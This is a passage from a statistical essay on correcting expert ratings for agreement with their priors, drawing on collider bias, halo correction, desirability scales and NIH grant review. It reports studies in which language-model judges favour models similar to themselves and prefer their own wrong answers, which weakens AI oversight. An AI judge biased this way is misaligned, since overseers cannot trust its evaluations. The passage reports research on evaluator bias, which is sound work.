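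A panel provides more data than that plot, because several economists read each recommendation. The analyst can compare the pooled slope with the slope among economists who read the same recommendation. Under the model, the informed panel's slope falls from 0.55 to 0.40 and the uninformed panel's doesn't change. This drop shows that the recommendations matching the economists' priors also contain something that appeals to readers on both sides. That quality might be correctness, but the slopes would be the same if it were a familiar style of argument that persuades economists whether or not the conclusion is true.

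Another approach, from Chernozhukov and colleagues, bounds the bias from an unmeasured variable by assuming a maximum for how much it explains. In their example, from a survey about the war in Darfur, an estimated effect of about 0.1 could fall to about 0.074 if the unmeasured variable were as strong as the measured ones. For the panel, suppose correctness explains at most 10% of the variation in ratings that agreement leaves unexplained, and at most 25% of the variation in agreement. The fitted slope of 0.55 is then wrong by at most about 0.15, so γ is at least 0.40. This helps to estimate γ but doesn't show whether to subtract it, because the 25% limit already assumes that ρ is no higher than 0.5.

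The missing information has to come from an outside measure of correctness, such as questions on which good evidence later arrived. Thirty such questions may be too few. With that many, the standard error of one economist's ρ is about 0.18 when the true value is near zero, which is as large as the whole gap between priors that are worthless and priors that should get added weight. Pooling economists helps only to the extent that their opinions differ. The questions researchers can check may also be the ones economists already understand best, in which case ρ would be lower on the rest.

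### What the regression looks like when the truth is known

When language models grade other models on questions with known answers, researchers can run the regression that the panel's analyst can't. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to 8,707 exam-style questions. The judges marked each written answer right or wrong without seeing the correct one. The researchers also gave every model a multiple-choice version of the questions and used the results to calculate its accuracy and how similar its answers were to each judge's.

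The scores a judge gave to models correlated with the models' similarity to that judge, at 0.84 on average. Some of that correlation could have been deserved, since accurate models tend to agree with an accurate judge. Controlling for accuracy left correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Accuracy also had a separate positive effect on scores for every judge. One Qwen judge scored a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, when their accuracies on the multiple-choice version were 41% and 51%.

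These results support both halves of the model. Judges reward correctness and agreement separately, and a regression on agreement alone would mix the two. Goel and colleagues partly address this problem by subtracting the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies when they define similarity. In the yes-or-no example, where each party is right 70% of the time, only agreement above the expected 58% would count as excess. A correction based on excess agreement would no longer penalise an adviser for being right as often as an informed evaluator, but an analyst needs to know both accuracies to calculate the excess.

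### When evaluators differ

When a model judges its own answer against another model's, its own answer serves as something like a prior. Early studies found that models tend to prefer their own answers, but *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that they could not cleanly separate this preference from real differences in quality. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated the two with mathematics, factual and coding questions that had checkable answers. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven others.

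Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen judge in the study, was right in 97% of the mathematics cases where it preferred its own answer and exactly one of the two answers was right. The share was lower for weaker models, partly because the stronger model is usually the one that is right when two models differ. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own 86% of the time, one of the highest rates among the judges.

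Differences of this kind create a problem for corrections that estimate a separate slope for each evaluator. Suppose half the economists are specialists (ρ = 0.5), half are generalists (ρ = 0), and the two groups are otherwise identical. Raw ratings have a correlation with correctness of 0.50 for the specialists and 0.32 for the generalists. Separate regressions give the specialists a slope of 0.55 and the generalists 0.40, although agreement affects both groups equally. Because the correction subtracts more from the specialists' ratings, their correlation falls to 0.27, below the generalists' 0.35. With a single shared slope of 0.475, the specialists' correlation falls less, to 0.31, but is still lower than the generalists'.

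How well a judgment tracks the truth also depends on the adviser. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark an answer correct when they make the same mistake. They underrate more accurate models. The paper recommends calibrating each pair of model and judge against known answers. A single ρ for a panel of economists can likewise hide differences between advisers.

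If some evaluators are wrong more often than chance, ρ is negative, and the two routes from the facts to the rating work against each other. At ρ = −0.5, the raw rating has a correlation of only 0.11 with correctness, and the correction raises it to 0.27. Smit and colleagues give an example of opposing routes in simulated data on education and breast cancer. Education raised the risk by about 2 percentage points overall, but by 13 after they controlled for smoking, because education also made smoking less common. Controlling for a mediator can therefore enlarge an estimate as well as shrink it. For a panel, a negative ρ is plausible on questions that invite a common mistake, but an analyst would need known answers to tell whether the panel had faced such questions.

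### Curved and uneven effects

The formulas assume linear relationships, which is harmless when agreement is yes-or-no because a line through two averages always fits them exactly. Schomaker (2020), in *Regression and Causality*, calls such a model saturated and notes that the shape of the fit matters only when a variable can take many values, as agreement does when economists report probabilities.

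A flexible curve, such as the local averages that Huang and colleagues used to correct for length, would follow the agreement effect more closely than a straight line, but it would also remove more information about correctness. Subtracting the typical rating at each level of agreement removes everything the prior could predict about correctness, including what a straight line would leave in. If economists are well calibrated, most of that information lies in their strongest opinions, so the curve would remove the most information on the questions they know best.

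The reading effect may also depend on agreement. An economist might skim a page whose conclusion she shares but check every line of a page she disagrees with. β then has no single value, and the formula β(1 − ρ²) no longer describes what remains after the correction. Her ratings of the pages she skimmed contain little except her prior, so subtracting the effect of agreement removes most of their information, while her ratings of the pages she checked keep much more. Her adjusted ratings could be fairly good for finding the best of the recommendations she disagreed with and almost useless for choosing among those she agreed with.

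## False patterns created by sorting on agreement

Sorting recommendations by whether they agree with the economists' priors can make unrelated variables look related, because agreement is a *collider*, meaning that two other variables both affect it. An analyst who distrusts praise from people who already agreed can run into this problem by studying only the recommendations that contradicted those priors, although doing so avoids having to estimate a slope.

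Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, use the example of a party with 100 guests. Fifty eat tainted sandwiches, and ten arrive with flu. The two are unrelated, so five of the guests with flu eat the sandwiches and five don't. Either one causes a fever. A doctor who sees only the feverish guests will find that everyone who avoided the sandwiches has flu, compared with 10% of those who ate them. The sandwiches seem to protect against flu only because the doctor doesn't see the 45 guests who had neither flu nor a sandwich.

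For the economists, the prior and the advice together determine agreement. The prior can be a collider too, since both evidence and party loyalty may affect it.

### Keeping only the disagreements

Where the adviser contradicted an economist, agreement cannot have raised the rating, so the disagreements look like the clean part of the data. Suppose the analyst learns the right answers years later and uses only those questions to measure the adviser's accuracy. As before, the adviser is right with probability *a* and the panel's majority view with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree when exactly one of them is right. The adviser's accuracy on the disagreements is therefore

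*a*(1 − *q*) / (*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q*)

The table applies this to two advisers with different panels, each answering 100 questions.

| | Better adviser, expert panel | Worse adviser, weaker panel |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's true accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Panel's accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Adviser right, panel wrong | 8 | 24 |
| Adviser wrong, panel right | 18 | 24 |
| Adviser's accuracy on the disagreements | 31% | 50% |

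The better adviser now looks worse. An adviser exactly as accurate as its panel scores 50%, whether both are nearly perfect or barely better than chance.

Advisers compared with the same panel still rank in order of accuracy if their errors are independent of the panel's, but shared errors can change that order. For example, an adviser that is right on 82 of the 100 questions might share six of the expert panel's ten mistakes. It would then disagree with the panel 16 times and be right in four of those cases, or 25%, which ranks it below the 80% adviser.

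The selection is especially unfair to an adviser whose disagreements were used to choose the questions. Suppose two advisers are each 80% accurate, with independent errors, and the analyst keeps only the questions on which one of them contradicted the expert panel. That adviser is right on 31% of these questions and the other on 80%. The gap would probably be smaller with real questions, because both advisers tend to get hard questions wrong. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a benchmark for inferring facts about speakers from text, which deliberately oversampled cases where the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the existing labels. The annotators who relabelled these cases did not see the model's answers at first, but the paper still includes a warning to keep the selection in mind when looking at Claude's scores.

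Studies of how people use AI advice often keep only the cases where the human and AI recommendations differ, and some questions can only be answered with those cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that someone chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from a human's. When the two recommendations are identical, the person's choice doesn't show which one they followed.

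Some of the resulting scores still depend on how accurate the person was to begin with. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calculates over-reliance as the share of all initial disagreements in which AI advice led people to change a correct decision to an incorrect one. If the people in the table above always adopted the AI's answer, those who started out 90% accurate would score 69% for over-reliance and those who started out 60% accurate would score 50%, although both groups behaved identically. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) avoids this problem by calculating separate rates for cases where the AI was wrong and cases where it was right. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) prefers people's final accuracy after an initial disagreement, which it calls "more independent of human initial accuracy". But if both groups always followed the AI, that measure would be 31% for the initially more accurate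 group and 50% for the other.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Another shortcut is to pay for a careful second opinion only where the adviser and the economist disagree. In the earlier example, where each is right 70% of the time, they disagree on 42 of 100 questions, and a perfect recheck would show that the adviser was right on half of those. If the analyst assumes that the 58 agreed answers are correct, the adviser's accuracy appears to be 79%. The extra nine points come from questions that both got wrong and nobody rechecked. An adviser that copied the economist would appear to be 100% accurate, because there would be no disagreements to recheck. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well would expose the error.

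Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) describes it as the traditional way to evaluate a new diagnostic test when the accepted test is imperfect. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* pays special attention to its problems.

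The same problem arises when researchers score language models against human labels. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), a review of the cases where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators suggested that the model's true accuracy might be 91%. According to the study, that conclusion is premature because the annotators may also have made mistakes where the model agreed with them, though such mistakes are probably rare, since the agreed cases are probably easier.

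### When allegiance looks like ignorance

Suppose we ask 100 economists whether cities should cap rents. Half have seen good evidence for caps, and half belong to a party that supports caps. Party membership is unrelated to having seen the evidence, and either is enough to make an economist say yes.

| | Has evidence | No evidence | Share of "yes" holders with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party member | 25 say yes | 25 say yes | 50% |
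| Not a member | 25 say yes | 25 say no | 100% |

In the full group, half the members and half the non-members have evidence. But among those who say yes, all the non-members have it and only half the members do. An analyst who controls for the prior in a regression will find members 50 percentage points less likely to have evidence than non-members with the same prior, and may mistake their allegiance for ignorance.

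The comparison does have a legitimate use. If a party member tells a minister that she supports caps, he should treat her answer as a weaker sign of evidence than a non-member's, because she would have said yes with or without it. *Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data* (2018) notes that including a collider can improve a model's predictions, but that analysts should usually not control for one when estimating causal effects. In this example, party members know as much about housing as their colleagues, though their priors are a poorer guide to what they know. The minister would therefore be wrong to conclude that they know less, or to give less weight to their judgment of an argument.

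### How large the bias is, and which way it goes

The 50-point gap depends on evidence and allegiance being the only reasons to say yes. If a fifth of the economists with neither also said yes, the gap would be 33 points. The gap in the party example is more sensitive. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that it falls from 90 points to 26 if a fifth of the guests with neither flu nor food poisoning also develop a fever.

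The direction of the false association depends on how the causes of selection combine. Suppose two unrelated conditions each double a person's chance of going to hospital. If having both quadruples the chance, the conditions will still be unrelated among hospital patients. If having both raises the chance less than fourfold, patients with one condition will be less likely to have the other, and if it raises the chance more than fourfold, they will be more likely to have it. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the last case with figures that Berkson published in 1946. Diabetes and gallbladder inflammation are unrelated in his general population, but in the hospital 4.9% of patients with diabetes have the inflammation, compared with 3.3% of the others. With different admission rates, the association becomes negative.

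If both causes consistently push the collider in the same direction, controlling for it in a linear regression always creates a negative association between them. The false association is positive if they consistently push it in opposite directions.

Sometimes one of the sorted groups is safe to use. Piccininni and Stensrud (2026), in *Effects Conditional on Post-Treatment Events Generated by Independent Mechanisms*, consider a trial of plastic surgery that measures quality of life six months later. Some patients die, so the researchers can compare only the survivors. The comparison remains valid if the surgery kills only through a reaction to the anaesthetic that is unrelated to patients' other risks or their later quality of life.

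The same reasoning can apply to economists who say no. Suppose half of party members and half of non-members have evidence. Evidence persuades 60% of those who have it, loyalty independently persuades 60% of members, and an economist says no only when neither has persuaded her. Among those who say no, 29% of members and 29% of non-members have evidence, so there is no false pattern. Among those who say yes, 58% of members and 100% of non-members have it.

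Collider bias can also contribute to misleading results in real research. Schomaker describes several studies that associated heavier smoking with a lower risk of pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. These studies controlled for the week of delivery, which he identifies as a collider, but he attributes part of the result to controlling for a mediator.

Sorting ratings by agreement can produce a false reading effect. Suppose half the economists are specialists, who are right 90% of the time, and half are generalists, who are right 60% of the time. The adviser is right 80% of the time. Specialists mark every page one point lower than generalists, and neither group's scores depend on whether the advice is correct, so right and wrong advice get the same average score across the whole panel.

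An economist who disagrees with right advice must be wrong herself, so 80% of the economists who do so are generalists. Specialists make up 60% of those who disagree with wrong advice. Right advice therefore scores 0.4 points higher than wrong advice among the disagreements, but it scores 0.4 points lower among the agreements. A regression that controls for agreement takes a weighted average of these two differences and gives 0.12. In this case, keeping all the data distorts the estimate much less than discarding the agreements.

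### What a prior recorded in advance can control for

The economists state their priors before they read the advice, so the analyst can properly control for the prior when testing whether agreement affects ratings. For instance, economists who favour rent caps may rate everything more generously than those who oppose them. Controlling for the prior lets the analyst separate that difference from the effect of agreement.

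Statisticians have argued over whether every variable measured before a treatment is safe to control for. Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum recommended controlling for all such variables, but Judea Pearl objected that some can be colliders. He used one of Rubin's examples, a study of smoking and lung cancer that controls for seat-belt use. Attitudes to social norms may affect both smoking and seat-belt use, while attitudes to health may affect both seat-belt use and cancer risk. If the two attitudes are unrelated, controlling for seat-belt use creates a false link between smoking and cancer.

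For the panel, published research might influence both the adviser's recommendation and an economist's prior, while her politics influence both her prior and her ratings. In *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, Ding and Miratrix (2014) calculated how much bias this arrangement creates when all the relationships are linear. The bias is roughly the product of the four links' strengths. If each link has a strength of 0.3 out of a maximum of 1, the bias is only about 0.008 standard deviations. If each is 0.6, it is about 0.15.

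The economist's prior also affects her rating directly, so leaving it out causes a bias of its own. If that direct link is also 0.3, and the adviser can't see the priors, Ding and Miratrix's formulas give a bias of 0.027 without controlling for the prior and 0.008 with the control. They also examined cases where the earlier variable affects both the treatment and the outcome. Controlling for it gave the smaller bias in 71% to 75% of the combinations of link strengths they plotted, but those percentages don't show how common the combinations are in practice.

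*Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) reports that this kind of bias may not be serious unless there are strong dependencies and non-linear relationships. This is less reassuring for agreement than for most variables, because agreement depends on whether the prior and the advice match, which is a non-linear relationship. There could well be a strong dependency too, for example between an economist's politics and her prior on rent control.

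Controlling for the economists' priors removes what they already knew, even when the priors are recorded in advance, so priors are not a proper control when testing whether ratings track correctness. On the other hand, controlling for something that happens after a treatment isn't always wrong, as Schomaker points out.

### Matching the control to the question

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
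| Does agreement move ratings? | Ratings of the same recommendation by economists with different priors |
| Do ratings track correctness? | Ratings of right and wrong advice, without controlling for priors or agreement |
| Does reading the advice tell economists more than their priors did? | Ratings of right and wrong advice by economists with the same prior |
| How accurate is the adviser? | Its answers to all the questions, or to a random sample of them, against the right answers |
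| How easily do economists give way to advice? | Only cases where they first disagreed with it, with separate rates for right and wrong advice |
| Do party members know less than other economists? | All members with all non-members, whatever their priors |
| How likely is it that one economist's "yes" rests on evidence? | Economists with the same prior and the same allegiance |

Even among economists with the same prior, a difference between the ratings of right and wrong advice may partly reflect how harshly specialists mark.

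## Three cases checked against an outside measure of quality

We can tell whether subtracting the effect of agreement removes bias or knowledge only by using an outside measure of how good the advice was. Nobody seems to have checked this for experts' recorded priors, but researchers in other fields have faced a similar choice and had such a measure. Psychologists have argued over whether to remove a supervisor's general impression of a worker from the supervisor's ratings of the worker's skills, and over whether to correct personality questionnaires for people's wish to look good. The economist Danielle Li studied whether grant reviewers who work on an applicant's subject bring more knowledge or more favouritism to the decision.

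### General impressions in job ratings

People who rate someone on several qualities tend to rate them all high or all low. Thorndike (1920) named this error the "halo". In one set of teacher ratings he cited, general merit correlated 0.53 with voice, 0.63 with integrity and sincerity, and 0.80 with adaptability and resourcefulness. He thought such correlations reflected the real facts, the halo, and chance errors, which lower them. A teacher with a clear voice may well teach better, so the 0.53 correlation with voice need not be all error.

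In 1980, Frank Landy and colleagues proposed a way to subtract the halo. A later reply to critics, *Statistical control of halo* (Landy, Vance and Barnes-Farrell, 1982), describes it as subtracting the variance in overall ratings from the variance in ratings of particular skills. The supervisor gives each worker an overall rating and a rating for each skill. The analyst fits a line that predicts the skill ratings from the overall ratings, then keeps only the difference between each worker's actual and predicted skill ratings. This is the panel's correction, R − bA, with the overall rating in place of agreement.

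Employers often check a hiring test by seeing whether its scores predict supervisors' later ratings. Landy and colleagues claimed that skill ratings without the halo would be a purer standard for such checks. Whether this is true depends on what the overall rating contains. In an invented example, ratings of customer service correlate 0.6 with overall ratings, and a hiring test correlates 0.3 with the customer service ratings. If the test is uncorrelated with the overall ratings, subtracting the halo raises its correlation with the customer service ratings to about 0.38, because the correction removes only noise. If the test also correlates 0.3 with the overall ratings, the correction lowers that correlation to 0.15.

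If a supervisor has never seen a worker's test scores, they can't have influenced her general impression of the worker. If the scores still predict her impression, it probably reflects something real about the worker's performance. The exception is when something else, such as a privileged education, improves both the scores and the impression without improving the work.

K. R. Murphy objected, in *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* (1982), that the method treats every correlation between a particular skill and overall performance as the rater's error. People who serve customers well are usually better workers overall, so the method inevitably removes some true differences between workers. Murphy also thought that Landy and colleagues had chosen the wrong unit of analysis. C. L. Hulin and R. J. Harvey published critiques too, and together the critics challenged the method's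 logic, procedures and conclusions.

Landy and colleagues responded to the methodological criticisms by suggesting better ways to estimate how strongly ratings of different skills should be expected to correlate. With a good estimate, an analyst could remove only the correlation above that level. Goel and colleagues could do this for language models because they had an answer key. An employer would need to know how strongly workers' real skills correlate, but the ratings are often the only record of that.

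*Control of Halo Error* (1985) likewise warns that the method may remove true differences, and proposes a multiple regression that treats the halo as a suppressor. As with agreement, the regression estimates the weight of the general impression from the data. With the invented numbers above and the hiring test as the outside measure, that weight is −0.28 when the test is unrelated to the overall ratings and +0.19 when it is related, so the analyst would subtract some of the general impression in the first case and add some in the second.

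*Obtaining “Purer” or “Poorer” Criteria for Test Validation* (Nathan and Tippins, 1987) investigated whether subtracting a general impression gives employers a better standard for judging hiring tests. In 1990, Nathan and Tippins published a field study of how halo, the influence of such an impression on ratings, affects those judgments. *Is halo helpful?* (Goffin, Jelley and Wagner, 2003) cites the field study among works suggesting that halo can sometimes be beneficial.

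*Appraisal Ratings, Halo, and Selection*, a later study of retail sales staff, supports the same conclusion. It introduced a customer service questionnaire with three unrelated scales, covering dealing with people, emotions and energy, and solitary style. Supervisors rated the staff about eight weeks later. None of the three scales correlated with the supervisors' ratings, but an overall score derived from all three did.

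Weak correlations can combine to produce this result. If three unrelated scales each correlate at 0.15 with the ratings, their sum correlates at 0.26, and in a sample of a hundred people only the sum's correlation would stand out from chance. The study concludes that supervisors mostly report a global impression, and that this impression is a useful measure of overall performance. If so, subtracting that impression would remove most of what the questionnaire could predict. But the study did not try the subtraction. The questionnaire is also an awkward standard for judging the ratings, because employers collect ratings to check whether such questionnaires work.

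Goffin and colleagues randomly assigned 160 people to a control group or a group in which they induced a halo, meaning a general impression of the person being rated. Everyone watched videotaped job performances and rated them a day later. The induced halo had no significant effect on accuracy. Goffin and colleagues suggest that only naturally occurring halos may improve accuracy, which makes sense if a natural impression summarises what the rater has seen and an induced one doesn't. The absence of detectable harm from the induced halo is more surprising.

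Landy's suspicion of the halo also has some support. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, participants rated performers in sets of videotapes that varied widely in how strongly the performers' real skills were correlated. The correlations among the ratings hardly reflected those differences, and only extreme differences had a reliable effect. Much of the correlation between ratings therefore seems to come from the rater. This also makes it hard to tell from the size of a correlation how much of it to remove.

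Balzer and Sulsky's review, *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* (1992), found that measures of halo were unrelated to measures of how valid or accurate ratings were. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt's *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) argued that nobody had separated true halo from illusory halo, and called for a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research. The same objection could be made to the slope in the panel's regression.

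Landy's method subtracts a supervisor's overall rating of a worker. That rating partly reflects her opinion of the worker's particular skills, so subtracting it removes part of the judgment that the employer asked for. The panel's correction avoids this problem by using priors recorded in advance. Murphy's objection still applies to the panel, though, because an economist's prior can be right, just as a supervisor's general impression can.

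### Flattering answers in personality tests

Personality questionnaires usually ask people to describe themselves, and people may give answers that make them look good. Psychologists have tried to measure this tendency, called socially desirable responding, with separate scales. The Marlowe–Crowne scale has 33 true-or-false statements, and people score high if they claim many admirable but rare behaviours and deny many common ones that are frowned upon. An analyst can then subtract the part of each personality score that the desirability score predicts.

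The correction can be wrong for the few people who really do have rare virtues. A calm person who truthfully says she is calm may get a high desirability score, and the correction would then make her look more anxious than she is.

McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, used ratings by spouses as their outside measure. They compared these with self-ratings from 215 people aged 27 to 89 on traits related to neuroticism, extraversion and openness to experience. They then corrected the self-ratings with the Marlowe–Crowne scale and with another scale designed to detect lying. If the correction removed only flattery, the corrected self-ratings should have matched the spouses' ratings more closely, but in most cases they matched less closely.

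The clearest example is neuroticism, a tendency to experience distress. *Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings* (Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues, 2019) reports that self-ratings and spouses' ratings correlated at 0.58 before correction for Marlowe–Crowne desirability scores and 0.49 after it. The desirability scores correlated at −0.49 with self-rated neuroticism. If they had reflected only a way of answering, unrelated to the spouses' ratings, the correction would have raised the correlation between self-ratings and spouses' ratings to about 0.67. The fall to 0.49 implies that desirability scores also correlated with spouse-rated neuroticism, at roughly −0.3 to −0.4, so people with high scores seemed calmer to their spouses too.

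McCrae and Costa concluded that desirability scales mostly measure real traits, and questioned the widespread practice of using them to correct scores. They later left such scales out of the revision of their own personality inventory. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues list seven other studies that compared self-ratings with other people's ratings and found no improvement from the correction. They also note that many researchers considered the matter closed, citing a 1996 paper by Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss whose title calls social desirability in hiring a "red herring".

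Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues reopened the question by challenging the spouses' ratings. McCrae and Costa had assumed that one person's wish to look good would not influence the spouse's ratings. But people may also want to describe their partner favourably, and they largely agree about which qualities are favourable. If both partners flatter the same person in the same way, some of the agreement between their ratings comes from that flattery. A perfect correction would remove it, and the ratings would then agree less.

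To test this, Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues recruited 70 couples in Iceland. In each couple, one partner rated their own personality and the other rated that same partner. Both also completed the Marlowe–Crowne social desirability scale about themselves. The table shows how each partner's desirability score correlated with the ratings they gave.

| Trait | Self-ratings and own desirability score | Spouse's ratings and the spouse's desirability score |
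|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.38 | −0.27 |
| Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Openness | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Agreeableness | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The correlations for neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness were statistically significant in both columns. A wife's desirability score is based on how she describes herself, so Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues conclude that it can predict her ratings of her husband only because she tends to give flattering answers. This assumes that partners do not resemble each other. If agreeable people tend to marry agreeable people, and the scale partly measures agreeableness, as McCrae and Costa believed, a wife's score would contain some real information about her husband.

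Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues' figures also allow a rough check on whether shared flattery could explain McCrae and Costa's result. If both partners in every couple had exactly the same tendency to flatter, one partner's desirability score would correlate about −0.27 with the other's ratings of neuroticism. That is slightly weaker than the −0.3 to −0.4 that McCrae and Costa's figures imply. Real couples are surely less alike than that, so flattery alone probably doesn't account for the whole effect. But 70 couples is a small sample, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to −0.5. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues say their sample was also too small to show directly how the correction works in couples where both, one or neither of the partners give flattering answers.

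The value of the correction may also depend on what people stand to gain. McCrae and Costa acknowledged that their participants were anonymous volunteers with little reason to distort their answers. Job applicants have more reason to do so. In a 1997 experiment that Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues describe, telling people to make themselves look good made their self-ratings agree less with other people's ratings of them. The equivalent for the panel would be economists with a stake in which adviser wins. Ratings from economists with nothing to gain might need little correction, even if ratings from consultants to a property developer needed a lot.

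A desirability score describes a person's general tendency, whereas a prior is a belief about one question, so the numbers don't carry over to the panel, but the problem with the spouses does. An analyst might check adjusted ratings against the opinions of a second group of economists. Suppose both groups oppose rent caps. Adjusting the first group's ratings for that opinion will make them match the second group's opinions less closely, whether rent caps are harmful or both groups are wrong about them. In either case, the weaker match would look like lost expertise.

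### Expertise and bias in grant review

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, committees of working scientists score grant applications. The NIH then funds them almost entirely in order of score until the money runs out. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied how these committees treat applicants whose work is close to their members' own. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), describes the method in detail and links almost 100,000 applications to the committees that reviewed them.

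A study of funding decisions has to measure the quality of rejected projects too, which is harder than counting citations to the research a grant funded. Applicants for large NIH grants often have to show so many preliminary results that they have nearly finished the research, so they tend to publish it even if the NIH turns them down. Li therefore compared the words in each application's title with the titles and abstracts of the applicant's publications, and used citations to the matching articles as the measure of quality. She counted only articles published soon after the review, to keep the grant money from influencing the measure.

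Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Scientists whom reviewers cite probably do better work, and citations measure quality imperfectly. A simple comparison of close and distant applicants would therefore make part of the close applicants' deserved success look like favouritism.

Li used the structure of the committees to get around this. A committee typically had 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who served for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. The two groups had similar scientific qualifications, but permanent members had more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting whose work had been cited by the same total number of members but by different numbers of permanent members. For example, two applicants might each have been cited by two members, both permanent for one applicant and both temporary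 for the other. If the two applicants are equally good on average, a difference in their chances comes from having close reviewers with more influence.

The comparison would fail if permanent members tended to cite better applicants than temporary members did. As a check, Li compared the same applicant's results at different meetings, with different numbers of close reviewers present. This check assumes instead that any unmeasured changes in the quality of the applicant's proposals are unrelated to who was on the committee.

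A reviewer who knows a field can tell its good projects from its bad ones more reliably, so her presence should help strong applicants in that field and hurt weak ones. A reviewer who is biased towards her field should help strong and weak applicants in it alike. On a graph of the chance of funding against quality, expertise makes the line steeper and bias raises it. The table illustrates this with hypothetical chances of funding.

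| Quality of application | Distant reviewers | Close reviewers, expertise only | Close reviewers, bias only | Close reviewers, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Medium | 15% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| High | 20% | 25% | 25% | 30% |

When close reviewers are both biased towards applicants and better at judging their work, weak applicants may do no worse with them than with distant reviewers, because the bias offsets the better judgment. Something like this seems to have happened at the NIH. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, summarise Li's study as finding that committees with close permanent members were better at identifying strong proposals but no better at identifying weak ones.

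The 2017 article reports that reviewers were better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The 2013 draft estimates the overall advantage. Each additional close permanent member, with the total number of close members unchanged, raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as improving quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

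### What excluding close reviewers would cost

If the NIH excluded closely linked reviewers, the average quality of the projects it funds would fall by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of Li's article. The 2013 draft of the article estimated the loss at 2 to 3%, with quality measured by later citations and publications. It also found that committees differed considerably in how well they chose projects, and that ignoring these connections appeared to make both good and bad committees choose less well.

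A loss of 3% is small enough that it could become a gain in a field where reviewers know less or favour their friends more. The estimate also leaves out some harms of bias, because it relies on citations to the work of people who entered the field. Li told the American Economic Association that students from minorities or rural institutions might decide not to enter a field that looks like a club.

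Excluding a reviewer removes her sharper judgment along with her favouritism, which in the table takes applicants from the last column back to the first. Subtracting a fixed amount for her bias could in principle do better. Taking five percentage points off every chance in the last column leaves 5%, 15% and 25%, the chances under expertise without bias. Doing the same for advice would mean estimating how generously specialists rate advice on a subject at each level of correctness, then deducting that amount from all their ratings on that subject.

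The deduction has to equal the bias alone. If close applicants are also better on average, the raw gap between close and distant applicants includes an advantage they earned, and deducting the whole gap would remove that advantage. The panel's fitted slope has the same problem because it includes part of the reading effect. Li could estimate the bias only because she had a measure of quality and a source of variation in closeness that did not depend on quality.

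A deduction may also fail if reviewers know about it. Li models a reviewer who advises a committee and benefits personally when it funds research in her area. Suppose the committee wants to fund only projects with an expected quality above 60 out of 100, and the benefit is worth 10 points to her. She will recommend every project in her area that she expects to score above 50. The committee knows about her bias, but a recommendation doesn't show whether she expects 55 or 90. If it asked for her estimate and deducted 10, she could add 10 first. In the model, the committee does best to accept her recommendations if her bias is moderate. When the bias is too large, her advice becomes useless and the committee funds nothing in her area.

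Economists on a panel might inflate their ratings like this if they care which recommendation wins, for example because they have campaigned against rent control for years. An economist whom the analyst pays to rate 150 unrelated questions probably wouldn't.

Citations are also a doubtful measure of research quality. Li used them both to decide who was close to whom and to measure quality. A reviewer who follows a field closely may be good at guessing what her colleagues will cite without being any better at judging what is sound. If the whole field is pursuing a mistaken idea, her judgment will look excellent until the mistake is discovered. The equivalent for a recommendation on rent caps would be to score economists by how often other economists later approved of their advice, instead of by what happened to rents.

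The NIH destroys the records of individual reviewers' scores after each meeting, so Li could observe only what whole committees decided. Her data therefore can't show whether the permanent members' extra influence works through the discussion or through their votes. An analyst with a panel of economists would be better able to tell, since she has each economist's rating.

### Individual reviewers and their errors

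Franzoni and colleagues did have individual scores, from 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of research, from 2012 to 2018. To measure each reviewer's expertise on a proposal, they used a language model to compare the proposal's title and summary with the reviewer's earlier publications. They then tracked the funded projects' publications, citations and influence outside academia for at least five years.

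Overall, reviewers' scores were poor predictors of how funded projects turned out. Scores from reviewers with expertise in the proposal's subject were strong predictors, while those from other reviewers were not. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions, but their scores predicted outcomes no better than other reviewers' scores did.

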